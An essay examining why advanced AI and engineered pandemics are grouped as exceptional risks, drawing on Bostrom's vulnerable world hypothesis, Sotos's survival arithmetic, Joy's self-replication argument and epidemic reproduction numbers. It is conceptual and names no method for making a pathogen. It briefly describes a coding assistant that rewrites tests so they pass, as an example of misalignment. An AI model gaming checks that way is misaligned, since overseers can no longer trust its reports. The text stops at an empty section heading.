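# Why engineered pandemics are grouped with AI as a second exceptional risk

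## What is claimed when AI and engineered pandemics are set apart

Some people who welcome nearly all new technology make an exception for advanced artificial intelligence, and many of them make a second exception for biotechnology that could produce an engineered pandemic. This combination is most familiar from effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to try to work out where money and effort do the most good. *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA* (Daniel, 2021) compares effective altruists with the progress studies community, whose members study how technological and economic progress came about so that they can keep it going. The two groups mostly agree about the past, and both think the Industrial Revolution did an enormous amount for human well-being. But the progress community worries most that growth will stall, while effective altruists worry more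 about catastrophes from new technologies, and the two that Daniel names are misaligned AI and engineered pandemics.

In the comments on that post, Jason Crawford, founder of The Roots of Progress, complained of hearing "a kind of generalized fear of progress". The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that the fear covers only specific areas, such as "AGI and certain kinds of bio", and that he favours progress elsewhere. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that matches people at most intellectual tasks.) Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk* magazine, gave Crawford a similar account three years later in *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!* (2024). Collier said that effective altruists' worries are "mostly confined" to large general-purpose AI models and gene synthesis, the manufacture of DNA to order, and that many of them are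 "temporarily embarrassed techno-optimists" at heart.

### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of humanity's potential. The clearest example is an asteroid large enough to kill everyone. Daniel also counts permanent stagnation, in which nobody dies early but the future never gets much better than the present. Cremer and Kemp (2024) object to this breadth in *Democratising Risk*. They argue that the dominant approach in the field measures existential risk by the loss of very large quantities of value, which brings in utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people do not hold. The definition matters especially for pandemics, because a plague that left scattered survivors in permanent ruin would be an existential catastrophe under the broad definition but not under one that required extinction.

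A global catastrophe is a disaster that causes death or ruin worldwide but from which humanity could recover. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed tens of millions of people, but the world's population and economy continued to grow afterwards.

An engineered pandemic is a pandemic caused by a pathogen that people designed or modified, whether they released it on purpose or by accident. For example, a virus altered in a laboratory might infect a worker and then spread around the world. Possible sources of an engineered pandemic include weapons programmes and gain-of-function research, in which experiments give a pathogen new or stronger abilities. A team might make an animal virus pass more easily between mammals to learn whether nature could produce the same change.

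Misaligned AI pursues aims its makers did not intend. A small example is a programming assistant that is told to make some software pass its tests and rewrites the tests instead. The fear is about far more capable systems with the same kind of fault. People who treat AI as an exceptional risk often worry about obedient systems too. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Nielsen (2024) points out that a perfectly obedient but extraordinarily powerful system could do terrible damage on behalf of a doomsday cult. Nielsen argues that how much power an AI confers matters more than whether a person or the machine is directing it.

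### Size, shared features and restraint

In what follows, "the pairing" means the claim that AI and engineered pandemics together form a class of exceptional technological risks. People who assert it are usually making three claims. The first is that both risks are very large, perhaps the largest there are, as the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates suggest. The second is that AI and engineered pathogens share properties that other technologies lack. The third is that societies should hold back these technologies, or parts of them, in ways that would be wrong for most others.

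The claim about features usually comes down to four criteria.

- **Self-replication:** the dangerous thing makes copies of itself, so that the harm can grow after release with no further effort from anyone, a point on which the computer scientist Bill Joy built a well-known essay in 2000.
- **Falling cost of access:** the money, skill and equipment needed to cause the harm shrink with time, so more and more people are able to cause it.
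- **Offence dominance:** causing the harm costs much less than preventing or containing it.
- **Irreversibility:** once the harm is under way, nobody can call it back or restore what it destroyed.

None of this follows from the claim about size, since two risks can be equally large for unrelated reasons. Nielsen comes close to saying that the features are not special to AI and biology. Nielsen is concerned with "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap procedures by which an individual or small group could do catastrophic damage to humanity. These could include deadly pandemics, but also easily built nuclear weapons, antimatter bombs and self-replicating nanobots. On this view, the danger comes from the power that scientific understanding gives to ordinary people, in whatever field it appears. Superintelligent AI is special mainly because it would make such recipes available sooner and might itself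 become a threat. Someone could accept all of this and still think that a class containing only two risks is too narrow.

A threat can also have these features without being capable of harm on the same scale. A computer worm copies itself, costs little to write and can be far cheaper to launch than to clean up after, but hardly anyone expects one to end civilisation.

In the exchange under Daniel's post, Crawford accepted that huge catastrophic and even existential risks may lie ahead, but he was not convinced that slowing down reduces them. He thought more knowledge, wealth and infrastructure might protect people better. In the conversation with Collier, he supports testing AI models before release, monitoring them in use, and hardening the world against pandemics. He opposes licences for AI chips or training runs, and any new agency with the power to approve AI systems before release. He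 also sees serious harm in restraint. In *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies* (2021), he argued that if faster progress could end poverty a century sooner, then failing to speed it up should count as a global catastrophe, or close to one.

A 2021 reply under the same post separates the claims in another way. Its writer regards AI and biological catastrophe as the risks most worth reducing, but sees the question of delay differently for each. The writer finds "a good case for delay" in synthetic biology, because known technologies do not provide the means to kill most of the world's population, and extra years would give time for better defences and law enforcement. For AI, the writer thought that delay might help or hurt, depending on whether the world was becoming better or worse prepared, and that money would do more good in safety research than in a diffuse attempt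 to slow the field. Opinion about slowing AI has moved a good deal since then, but it is still coherent to consider both risks very large and see a case for delaying only one of the technologies.

Even for biology alone, a large risk does not settle whether to delay science. *Report on the Desirability of Science Given New Biotech Risks* assumes that a "time of perils" begins at some future date, when people can abuse new scientific capabilities and so raise human mortality, possibly to the point of extinction. It compares an extra year of science, with its gains in health and income, to an extra year before the perils start. Delay has value in the model because there is some chance that humanity never goes through that period. But the answer depends on the size of the benefits as well as the danger, so a person who believed in the danger could still choose the extra year of science.

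Finally, many technologies are restricted even though nobody thinks they threaten humanity's survival. Slow Boring's *The Techno-Optimist's Fallacy*, an essay by the journalist Matthew Yglesias, uses the example of fentanyl to argue that pharmaceutical research is a great boon, but that there is still a strong case for limiting who may make and sell its products. So the claim about restraint has to mean something stronger than "regulate this", or it would apply to most of medicine. People like Shah mean holding back progress in a field, which affects research and development as well as sale and use. Whether to do that is partly a question of values. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* concludes that the governance of gain-of-function experiments was always a political issue, and that virologists were wrong to treat it as a technical problem for specialists.

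### People who make only one exception

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superintelligent AI would lead to human extinction, present it as the only exception to their support for technology. In *Are you anti-technology?*, a page on their book's website, they say that they champion nuclear energy, cryonics, the augmentation of human intelligence, and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a treatment or vaccine. They also argue that industrialisation was worth the harm from London's coal-burning, including lung cancers. They treat AI differently because it puts the whole species at risk. They name no second exception, though this reason would seem to cover any pathogen that could kill everyone.

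Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar point in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025). He describes a lifelong fascination with technology and says he has reluctantly concluded that AI systems are strange creatures which people must learn to see as they are. The pairing also appears, loosely, far from effective altruism. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *On AI, let’s not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026), compares current AI headlines to the story of gain-of-function research. Its writer treats it as settled that such research caused the Covid-19 pandemic, though this is still disputed.

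### Is "technology" one reference class?

Calling AI and engineered pandemics exceptions implies a rule that new technology turns out well. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argued that there is no such rule in *The “technology" bucket error* (Elmore, 2023), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum just after a debate there about whether to pause. A bucket error is the mistake of treating separate things as one. The stock example is a little girl who believes that being a writer and spelling correctly are the same, and so cannot admit to misspelling a word. Elmore thinks people make this mistake with "technology". The category includes controlled fire, ploughs, glucose monitors, hair clips and computer viruses, which have so little in common that knowing something is a technology doesn't help predict whether it will be good or bad. AI could as accurately be called a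 weapon or an "alien mind", and each label would suggest a different forecast.

Elmore rejects the inference that worry about AI is probably wrong because people have always worried about new technology and have usually been wrong. She just as firmly rejects the reverse inference, from the harms of technology to harms from AI. She would instead reason directly about what a more intelligent entity could do, helped by much narrower comparisons, such as with other machine-learning models when predicting AI's capabilities.

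Matthew Barnett, replying in the comments, mostly agreed that the details of AI should decide the matter, but he defended a general presumption in favour of technology as a starting point. He compared it to the rule that lying is bad. He knows that some lies are justified, but the rule reminds him to demand strong evidence before deciding that a particular lie is, and using it doesn't mean he thinks all lies are alike. Barnett thinks the presumption matters more because most people tend to be pessimistic about anything new, and that bias probably affects their view of AI.

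This seems right as far as it goes, and Elmore said she agreed with most of it, but the historical record supports the presumption less in this case than it appears to. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that the good average effect of past inventions is a reliable guide if we already know that no ruinous invention is waiting to be found. The record cannot establish that. Elmore notes that people who say the world has never ended could not have observed anything else, since nobody would be around to report it if it had. A long run of beneficial inventions therefore tells us a lot about ordinary harms, from which people recover and learn, but very little about extinction. This doesn't show that AI or any branch of biology is dangerous, only that the evidence has to come from somewhere other than the record.

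*AI risks are not fundamentally unique* disputes even this, arguing that major technologies have always destroyed what people thought of as the world. Its example is agriculture, which would have looked like an existential risk to a tribe of hunter-gatherers, who in an important sense would have been right. The comparison is a fair warning against assuming that one's own way of life is the only one worth having, but it is less persuasive about extinction. Farming left descendants who could judge the change and correct some of its faults, whereas a pandemic that killed everyone would leave nobody to do so.

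Elmore then asked Barnett why he did not already regard AI as an exception. Barnett answered that he had seen no good argument that catastrophe is the default outcome when businesses follow their usual incentives, and that AI fits the general trend unless catastrophe is probable. Julian Hazell, another commenter, thought this was the wrong threshold. Hazell argued that if AI had a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophe and a 90 per cent chance of leading to wonderful worlds, it would probably be good, but the risk would still be far too high, given the stakes and the difficulty of changing course afterwards.

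If AI has a 90% chance of producing a gain G and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophic loss L, its expected value is 0.9G − 0.1L, which is negative whenever L is more than nine times G. Whether L is that large depends on what one counts as lost, and so on the same disagreement about value that Cremer and Kemp raise over the definition of existential risk. Barnett called existential risk from AI "way too high" and supported safety research and careful regulation. He denied only that AI is an exception to the rule that technology is good, since in the most probable scenario it might be the best technology ever. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether "exception" means a technology that will probably turn out badly, or one whose worst outcome is bad enough to justify special treatment even though it will probably turn out well.

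The pairing requires only the latter sense, so its defenders need not think that biotechnology as a whole will do more harm than good, and few do. They do need evidence about the particular technology, and it must concern the worst outcomes more than the likely ones. They also need to explain why the usual way of dealing with new dangers, letting them appear and then fixing them, would fail. Hazell's remark about changing course and the four criteria are both arguments of this kind.

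They must also show that restraint would help. One reader of Yglesias's essay objected that sensible techno-optimists never claimed that every invention is good, but doubt that activists and officials can tell which ones to stop. That objection holds even if the danger is real, and it may be stronger against restraining one technology than the other. Crawford thinks a short moratorium on a field sometimes makes sense while people work out safety problems, and notes that genetics has had one or two, but he fears that calls to steer AI will turn into calls to halt it. Someone who wants to restrain both technologies could answer him with a separate argument for each, but grouping them implies that a single set of reasons applies to both.

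## The vulnerable world hypothesis and where each technology falls in it

Explaining both exceptions with the same reasons would require a general account of how a technology could ruin the civilisation that invents it. The most influential account is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful, or a mix of harm and good). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, and he credits luck more than wise policy.

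### "Easy nukes"

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, on a walk he took after reading that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough to make one.

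Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing he would have had to tell them why, which would spread the idea. A government that believed him could close the physics departments, but the expelled students would try to guess the reason, and scientists abroad would discover the method themselves. Confiscating the materials would hardly work either, because modern societies need metal. Sooner or later, nihilists, extortionists and the merely curious would destroy many cities. In Bostrom's optimistic version, the survivors abandon the cities, give up electricity and glass, and live under constant surveillance. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can assemble another bomb.

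### What the hypothesis is

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point gain capabilities "that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This condition, which describes the world today, has three parts:

- **Limited preventive policing:** states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
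- **Limited global governance:** the world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, especially when their vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives:** many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few actors, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

"Devastation" means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half lasting over a decade. Fifteen per cent is now about 1.2 billion people and, as a share of the population, more than double the toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. A world that lost that many people could still recover, so this would be a global catastrophe but not necessarily an existential one. Someone can therefore accept the hypothesis and still doubt that any technology threatens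 human survival. Bostrom also defines a stricter version that requires an existential catastrophe, but he mostly uses the lower threshold because he wants to know what would justify drastic changes in policing and government. Even people who distrust surveillance might accept much more of it to prevent the repeated destruction of whole regions.

Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis "an open question", though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilisation is not necessarily doomed, because people might leave the default condition in time or a later invention might make protection practical.

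### Four types of vulnerability

In a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly devastate civilisation with it. "Easy nukes" is the main example.

In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches were hard to detect. The superpower that struck first would have destroyed the other and survived fairly well itself, so fear alone could have led either side to attack.

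Type 2b covers harms that build up from many small actions, each of which benefits the person who takes it. The example is a planet whose climate is far more sensitive to greenhouse gases than Earth's, so that ordinary driving and farming warm it by 15 or 20 degrees.

In Type 0, devastation happens by accident. A technology carries a hidden danger, and well-meaning people go ahead with it because they believe the benefits outweigh the harms. Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that converts the Earth into "strange matter". He considers this extremely unlikely, but experts do miscalculate. The scientists behind the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of six megatons and got 15, because they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute.

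Types 1 and 2a differ mainly in how unusual the destructive motive has to be. In Type 1 the motive is very rare, but so many people have the means that somebody is likely to have both. In Type 2a few people have the means, such as the handful of leaders who could launch a nuclear first strike. The danger is small if only one leader in a million would ever launch one, but large if the situation gives normal leaders a reason to.

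### Why a pathogen needs to be less easy than a bomb

Bostrom compares two imaginary technologies that are equally hard to use. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky bomb with a yield of a few kilotons. Terrorism would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive, and the world might not count as vulnerable. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the same kind of team needs a year to produce a biological agent that can kill billions after release at a single point. Bostrom thinks this technology would probably destroy civilisation within a few years. He notes that al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

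If each bomb killed 100,000 people, attackers would need about 12,000 bombs to kill 15 per cent of humanity, but one release of the agent would be enough. A Type-1 vulnerability can therefore arise when it is extremely easy to do moderate harm, or only moderately easy to do extreme harm. Bostrom assumes the agent's properties, so the comparison does not show that anyone could make such an agent.

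### The arithmetic of the apocalyptic residual

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. Suppose N people are able to carry out an attack and each has an independent probability p of being willing. The probability of at least one attempt is then 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at one in a million, this is about 1 per cent if 10,000 people are able, 10 per cent if 100,000 are, and 63 per cent if a million are. While this probability is small, it grows roughly in proportion to the number of people who are able.

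This formula leaves out time. John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, adds it in a model of how long civilisations last. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017), E is the number of actors able to end civilisation and P is the probability that each of them does so in a given year. The chance of surviving y years is (1 − P)^(Ey), and the median survival time is roughly 0.7/(EP) years. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021) calculates that if P is one in a million, the median is 231 years with 3,000 such actors and 23 years with 30,000.

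The answer depends heavily on E and P, which nobody has measured. As a rough stand-in for E, Sotos counted about 180,000 scientists who had published at least five papers on genetic techniques over eight years. With that E and a P of one in a million, civilisation's median lifespan would be less than four years. For a median of a century, P would have to be about one in 26 million. The count is also only a guess at how many people could use some future technique, since the model does not assume that one exists today.

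The most questionable assumption is that ability and motive are independent. Skilled people may be less willing to act than others, because scientific training takes years and colleagues may notice someone who is violent or delusional. If they were ten times less likely to be willing, a million of them would give a 10 per cent chance of an attempt instead of 63 per cent. But skilled people could also be more willing than others, because a person who wants to destroy civilisation has a reason to acquire the skills. In Sotos's model, a single able person who is certain to act reduces the survival time to zero.

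The actors also have to be independent of each other, although Bostrom himself expects that a first attack would give other people the idea. Sotos assumes that the technology always works and that its first use ends civilisation, but most real plots might fail.

Even repeated releases of a deadly agent might not cause extinction. Sotos describes an earlier model, published by Cooper in 2013, in which each of ten billion people has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing an agent that kills about half the population. In this model, humanity lasted 8,000 years on average before dying out. But at the starting population, those odds imply about a thousand releases a year, so devastation in Bostrom's sense would come almost immediately.

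### Biotechnology is Type 1 and an AI race is Type 2a

Biotechnology is Bostrom's leading real-world candidate for Type 1. In the paper's opening example, better tools for amateur "biohacking" might let anybody with basic training in biology kill millions. AI appears instead under Type 2a. Note 29 gives the real-world example of a race to develop superintelligence, in which the leading developer might have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing the lead to a rival who will take greater risks. A disaster could happen even if no developer wanted one, because each gains from going faster while the whole world bears the risk.

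On Bostrom's theory, the two technologies are dangerous for different reasons and need different remedies. Against Type 1 he proposes preventive policing good enough to catch individuals before they act. Against Type 2a he proposes global governance strong enough to make rival powers keep an agreement. He suspects that more domestic surveillance might make Type 2a worse, since states with tight control over their people have fought the bloodiest wars. Changing people's attitudes could also help with Type 2a, where a few governments may decide the outcome, but it does much less for Type 1. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether devastation would take one willing person or thousands. If the required number is equally likely to fall anywhere across four powers of ten, halving the residual makes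 a difference in only about 7.5 per cent of cases.

The vulnerable world hypothesis complicates the pairing of AI with engineered pandemics. It puts both in one class, but that class also includes nuclear first strikes and runaway warming, and the two technologies fall in different parts of it.

The division is less tidy than it appears in note 29, because the types classify scenarios and one technology can appear in several. Bostrom lists biological weapons alongside AI as possible future sources of Type 2a, if states had strong incentives to use them. An AI system would fit the definition of Type 0 if its makers faced no competition and wrongly thought it was safe. The remedies also overlap. Preventive policing against a pandemic weapon fails if even one country declines to take part, so Type 1 may require global governance too.

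AI misuse could also belong to Type 1. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) uses the vulnerable world hypothesis to explain why the power AI confers would be dangerous even if the system were obedient. If AI helped ordinary people find and follow "recipes for ruin", it would raise N in the formula above.

Sotos treats a superintelligence as one more actor and concludes that it hardly matters. If 3,000 people can already end civilisation, adding a machine with the same odds of doing so as each of them shortens the median survival time by only 28 days. But this conclusion depends on giving the machine the same odds as a person. Sotos also considers a machine with a 5 per cent chance per year, equivalent to 50,000 extra people, which by his formula would cut the median from 231 years to about 13. A machine that taught its users could also add thousands of capable people instead of one actor.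 Sotos makes a similar point when he says he most fears "savant" software, which outperforms people in only one or a few fields and which malicious people could use to design a microbe.

AI misuse therefore fits Type 1, at least where AI makes mass destruction easier for individuals. But where the weapon is a pathogen, AI is a cause of the biological danger rather than a second technology that is dangerous in the same way.

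### Differential technological development

Bostrom rejects a general halt to technology because he thinks it is unrealistic and would mean permanent stagnation, which he considers an existential catastrophe. He prefers differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Even if everything that can be invented eventually will be, the order matters, because a defence that arrives before the corresponding weapon may prevent the disaster. This approach assumes that people can partly tell in advance which technologies are dangerous, as if the texture of a ball in the urn gave some clue to its colour. Bostrom would discourage work on cheaper uranium enrichment by laser, and would have a few closely monitored companies supply synthetic DNA instead of letting anyone buy a machine to make it. He would also put more effort into monitoring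 disease outbreaks.

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that governments probably can't do this well. A ban on laser enrichment would bind firms that want to generate electricity, but probably not North Korea, and a clumsy regulator might hold back protective inventions along with dangerous ones. The essay argues that if every black ball has an "antidote", faster progress on all fronts is safer because the antidotes would arrive sooner. A commenter on the essay replied that discovering a protection is not the same as deploying it. A weapon may need to work only once, while some protections have to be in place everywhere, all the time. This reply seems strong, but how far it applies to vaccines or masks depends on what they cost.

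Dangerous and protective work are especially hard to separate in AI. Nielsen argues that research on making AI controllable also makes it easier to sell, which speeds up the development of more powerful systems. Markets also undersupply safety because its benefits go to everyone, and Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, suggests a tax on the harms from AI, similar to a carbon tax.

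### Is the world becoming more vulnerable?

The economist Robin Hanson responded to a draft of the paper in "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", a 2018 post on the blog Overcoming Bias. Many people in technology were then saying that small groups could do more and more damage, but Hanson had never seen a data series showing this trend. He later added the writer Kevin Kelly's claim that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also added a finding by Anders Sandberg, a researcher on existential risk, that weapons became vastly more lethal up to the hydrogen bomb, but that the heavier ones need large support teams. Sandberg saw no strong trend in the damage done by small actors.

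This is good evidence against a steady rise in danger, but the hypothesis does not require one. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants might never have seen a fire, because carbon dioxide smothers ordinary ones. But once they understood enough chemistry, anybody with a little oxygen and a strong spark could perhaps set the whole surface alight, though Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations. The inhabitants' records would show no trend beforehand. The hypothesis is also hard to test because, as Nielsen says, it concerns all possible future technologies. Hanson's objection is therefore stronger against people who say the danger is already growing, and they need direct evidence about who can do what.

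### Fragility without a black ball

David Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* proposes a fifth kind of vulnerability, in which useful technologies come to depend on each other until one failure can bring down many. The danger then doesn't come from any single invention. In the simplest case, a system needs all of its parts, and each part i fails independently with probability F_i. The system then fails with probability 1 − ∏(1 − F_i), where ∏ means the product over all the parts. If a hundred parts each have a 1 per cent chance of failure, the system has a 63 per cent chance of failure. The apocalyptic residual is calculated the same way, with people in place of parts.

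Most of Manheim's examples are mundane. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers that had tried to protect their supply chains discovered that their various suppliers of metallic paint all got pigment from one factory. Firms underinvest in resilience because they bear only their own losses, not those of everyone who depends on them. Society would collapse only if there were also no simpler technology to fall back on, and if failures spread or shared a cause. Manheim thinks the risk is probably not yet critical, and notes that computer networks are robust because engineers designed them to be.

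Manheim regards his hypothesis as compatible with Bostrom's, but it weighs against grouping engineered pandemics with AI. If the problem is the accumulation of ordinary technology, there is no special reason to focus on AI and biotechnology. Preventive policing would also be useless, because such a danger needs no attacker.

### Is the cure worse than the disease?

To show what thorough preventive policing might look like, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name for a device with cameras and microphones. Software scans the recordings for suspicious activity, and officers step in when it finds any. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

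Overcoming Bias objects that Bostrom looks harder for new benefits of stronger governance than for new dangers. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* goes further and argues that a global surveillance state would increase existential risk. States have caused the events that came closest to Bostrom's threshold, such as the Mongol conquests, which may have killed more than a tenth of humanity. A world government would have to stay in power to do its job, so it would have a reason to crush dissent, and at least 15 per cent of the population might resist it.

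Several commenters on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* thought the essay misread Bostrom, who presents the hypothesis as one consideration in favour of surveillance and gives no overall verdict. He also warns that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end for good. The essay's author replied that the paper's summary of policy implications says civilisation "would need" ubiquitous real-time surveillance to be generally able to handle dangerous inventions. The text supports both readings, since Bostrom thinks general protection requires surveillance but leaves open whether that protection would justify it.

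Waiting for a clear threat before deciding is risky too. Bostrom notes that such a surveillance system would take years to build, while the warning might come only days ahead. Building it early and leaving it switched off would create what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". Nielsen hopes for "provably beneficial surveillance", which would carry very strong guarantees that it could detect catastrophic plots and leave people at least as free as they are now, but he has no design for it. More modest measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories, restrict liberty much less, though Bostrom says they would cover only some of the possible dangers.

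The objection is much stronger for Type 1 than for Type 2a. If almost anyone could start a pandemic, the authorities would have to watch almost everyone. A race to superintelligence might involve only a few companies and governments. Inspecting them would intrude far less on ordinary people's lives, as long as no one else could build such a system.

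## Self-replication and harm that grows after release

Most weapons do harm roughly in proportion to the effort and material the attacker puts into them. Destroying twice as many buildings takes about twice as many bombs. But neither the attacker's effort nor the starting material limits how much harm a weapon that copies itself can do.

### Joy's argument for a dangerous class

Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made self-replication the basis of his essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (*Wired*, April 2000). He grouped genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) because engineered organisms, robots and molecular machines could all reproduce. A bomb explodes once, he wrote, but "one bot can become many, and quickly get out of control".

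Joy's second premise was that individuals and small groups would be able to misuse the new technologies, since "knowledge alone" would be enough. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons had usually required large programmes. Joy also thought the usual controls would fail, because companies were developing the technologies for profit and military uses were hard to separate from commercial ones. He thought defences might be as dangerous as the threat. For example, the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, and Joy objected that it might attack the biosphere itself.

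Joy concluded that the only realistic choice was "relinquishment": not developing the most dangerous technologies and limiting the search for the knowledge behind them. His model was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries, and the treaties on biological and chemical weapons that followed. He admitted that inspecting a commercial industry would be much harder, and would require companies to give up some secrecy and individuals some privacy.

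Joy's two main premises are independent. Bostrom's imaginary "easy nukes" would need only knowledge and common materials, but they would not copy themselves. A contagious virus copies itself even if it is hard to obtain.

Joy's list also differs from today's pairing of AI and engineered pandemics. Nanotechnology has since dropped out of most versions, and the robots he feared were physical machines. He thought self-copying software was much less dangerous. After 25 years of work on computer networks, he wrote that at worst it disabled a machine or a network. Today's worries about AI are mostly about software, so anyone who extends Joy's argument to AI has to explain how copies of a program could cause the physical destruction he expected from robots. This is easier to imagine than it was in 2000, because computers now control much more of the physical world.

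### Early critics

The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* recommended the essay but doubted that a robotic world was possible "in our lifetimes, if at all". It argued that self-copying molecules were a long way from self-copying machines, and cited the "relative failure of artificial intelligence" as a warning against such forecasts. The point about AI has aged badly, but the doubt about self-copying machines has held up better because no robot yet builds copies of itself from raw materials.

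Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, objected more generally that nothing replicates on its own. They described an Australasian seaweed that had escaped from aquariums and was spreading over the sea floor off France and California because it had found a suitable habitat without predators, and the native seaweeds could not organise against it. People can organise, and have used sanitation, health codes and disease reporting to make their surroundings less hospitable to infections. They also compared Joy to Thomas Malthus, who calculated in the eighteenth century that the population would be 256 times larger by 2000, though it grew only about sixfold. They concluded that containing a self-replicating threat would almost certainly be easier than getting from the threats of their day to the annihilation of society.

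Some of their reassurance depended on the claim that computers could not learn "in any significant way", which is no longer true. They also argued that a virus that is too efficient kills its hosts and so stops itself spreading. This limit is real, but it may take effect too late. In 1950 Australian authorities released the myxoma virus to control rabbits, and the original strain killed more than 99 per cent of the animals it infected. Milder strains largely replaced it within a few years, because rabbits that lived longer passed on more virus. But by then the rabbit population had fallen from an estimated 600 million to about 100 million.

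### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists measure how well an infection spreads by its reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. If R stays at 2, one case leads to two, those two lead to four, and the tenth generation contains 2^10, or 1,024, new cases. If R stays at 0.9, each generation is on average a tenth smaller than the one before, and the outbreak dies out. The expected total, including the first case, is 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 cases.

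The threshold at R = 1 makes the criterion more precise. Below 1, contagion multiplies the number of people the attacker infects by a fixed factor. At 0.9, infecting 100 people leads to about 1,000 cases in all, and infecting 200 leads to about 2,000. Above 1, the number of people infected at the start hardly affects the total once an epidemic is under way. In the simplest model, in which people mix at random and become immune when they recover, an infection that starts with an R of 2 eventually reaches about 80 per cent of the population, whether it began with one case or a hundred. The size of the population, rather than the attacker's resources, then limits the harm.

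If the number of people each patient infects varies only by chance around an average of 2, about one in five outbreaks that begin with a single case will die out on their own. Doubling also cannot continue indefinitely, because the thirty-third generation would contain more people than there are on Earth. R falls as people become immune, and an R that began at 2 drops to 1 once half the population is immune. Brown and Duguid were therefore right that a replicator's surroundings limit its growth, but in this model an epidemic can still infect four-fifths of humanity unless people lower R sooner by changing their behaviour or using medical defences.

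R measures only how well an infection spreads. Colds spread very well but kill hardly anyone. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is the death of 15 per cent of the world's people. An infection that reached 80 per cent of the world would have to kill nearly one in five of those it infected to meet that threshold. Most estimates of the 1918 influenza's fatality rate are a few per cent.

### Cases that test the criterion

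Anthrax is often deadly, but it hardly ever passes from one person to another, so its R is close to zero. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American politicians and news organisations. Twenty-two people fell ill and five of them died. The bacteria multiplied inside each victim, but no victim infected anybody else. A larger anthrax attack could kill many more people, but as with a chemical weapon, the toll would depend on how much the attacker made and distributed. Toxins such as ricin do not replicate, although the Biological Weapons Convention covers them. Self-replication therefore makes harm grow from person to person only when an agent is contagious, which is a good reason to pair AI with engineered pandemics rather than with biological weapons in general.

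Gene drives meet the criterion but pose little direct danger to people, and the main worry is ecological damage. An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to about half its offspring. A gene drive raises that share, sometimes to nearly all of them, so a genetic change can spread through a wild population even if it doesn't benefit the animals. Researchers hope to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that carry malaria. A small release could in principle alter a whole species, but the change spreads only when the animals breed. A mosquito generation takes weeks, but a human generation takes decades, so there would be a long time to notice and respond to a gene drive in people.

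Invasive species also meet the criterion. The rabbits that the myxoma virus killed were largely descended from about two dozen that a landowner released in 1859. Rabbits ruined a great deal of farmland, but no one considers them a threat to civilisation.

Computer worms can spread faster than any disease. In January 2003 the Slammer worm at first doubled in number about every 8.5 seconds, and it reached most vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes. It disrupted cash machines and some airline bookings, but administrators soon brought it under control. Self-replication determines how far a harm can spread from a small start, but its severity depends on what each copy does.

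### What it takes for an AI system to replicate

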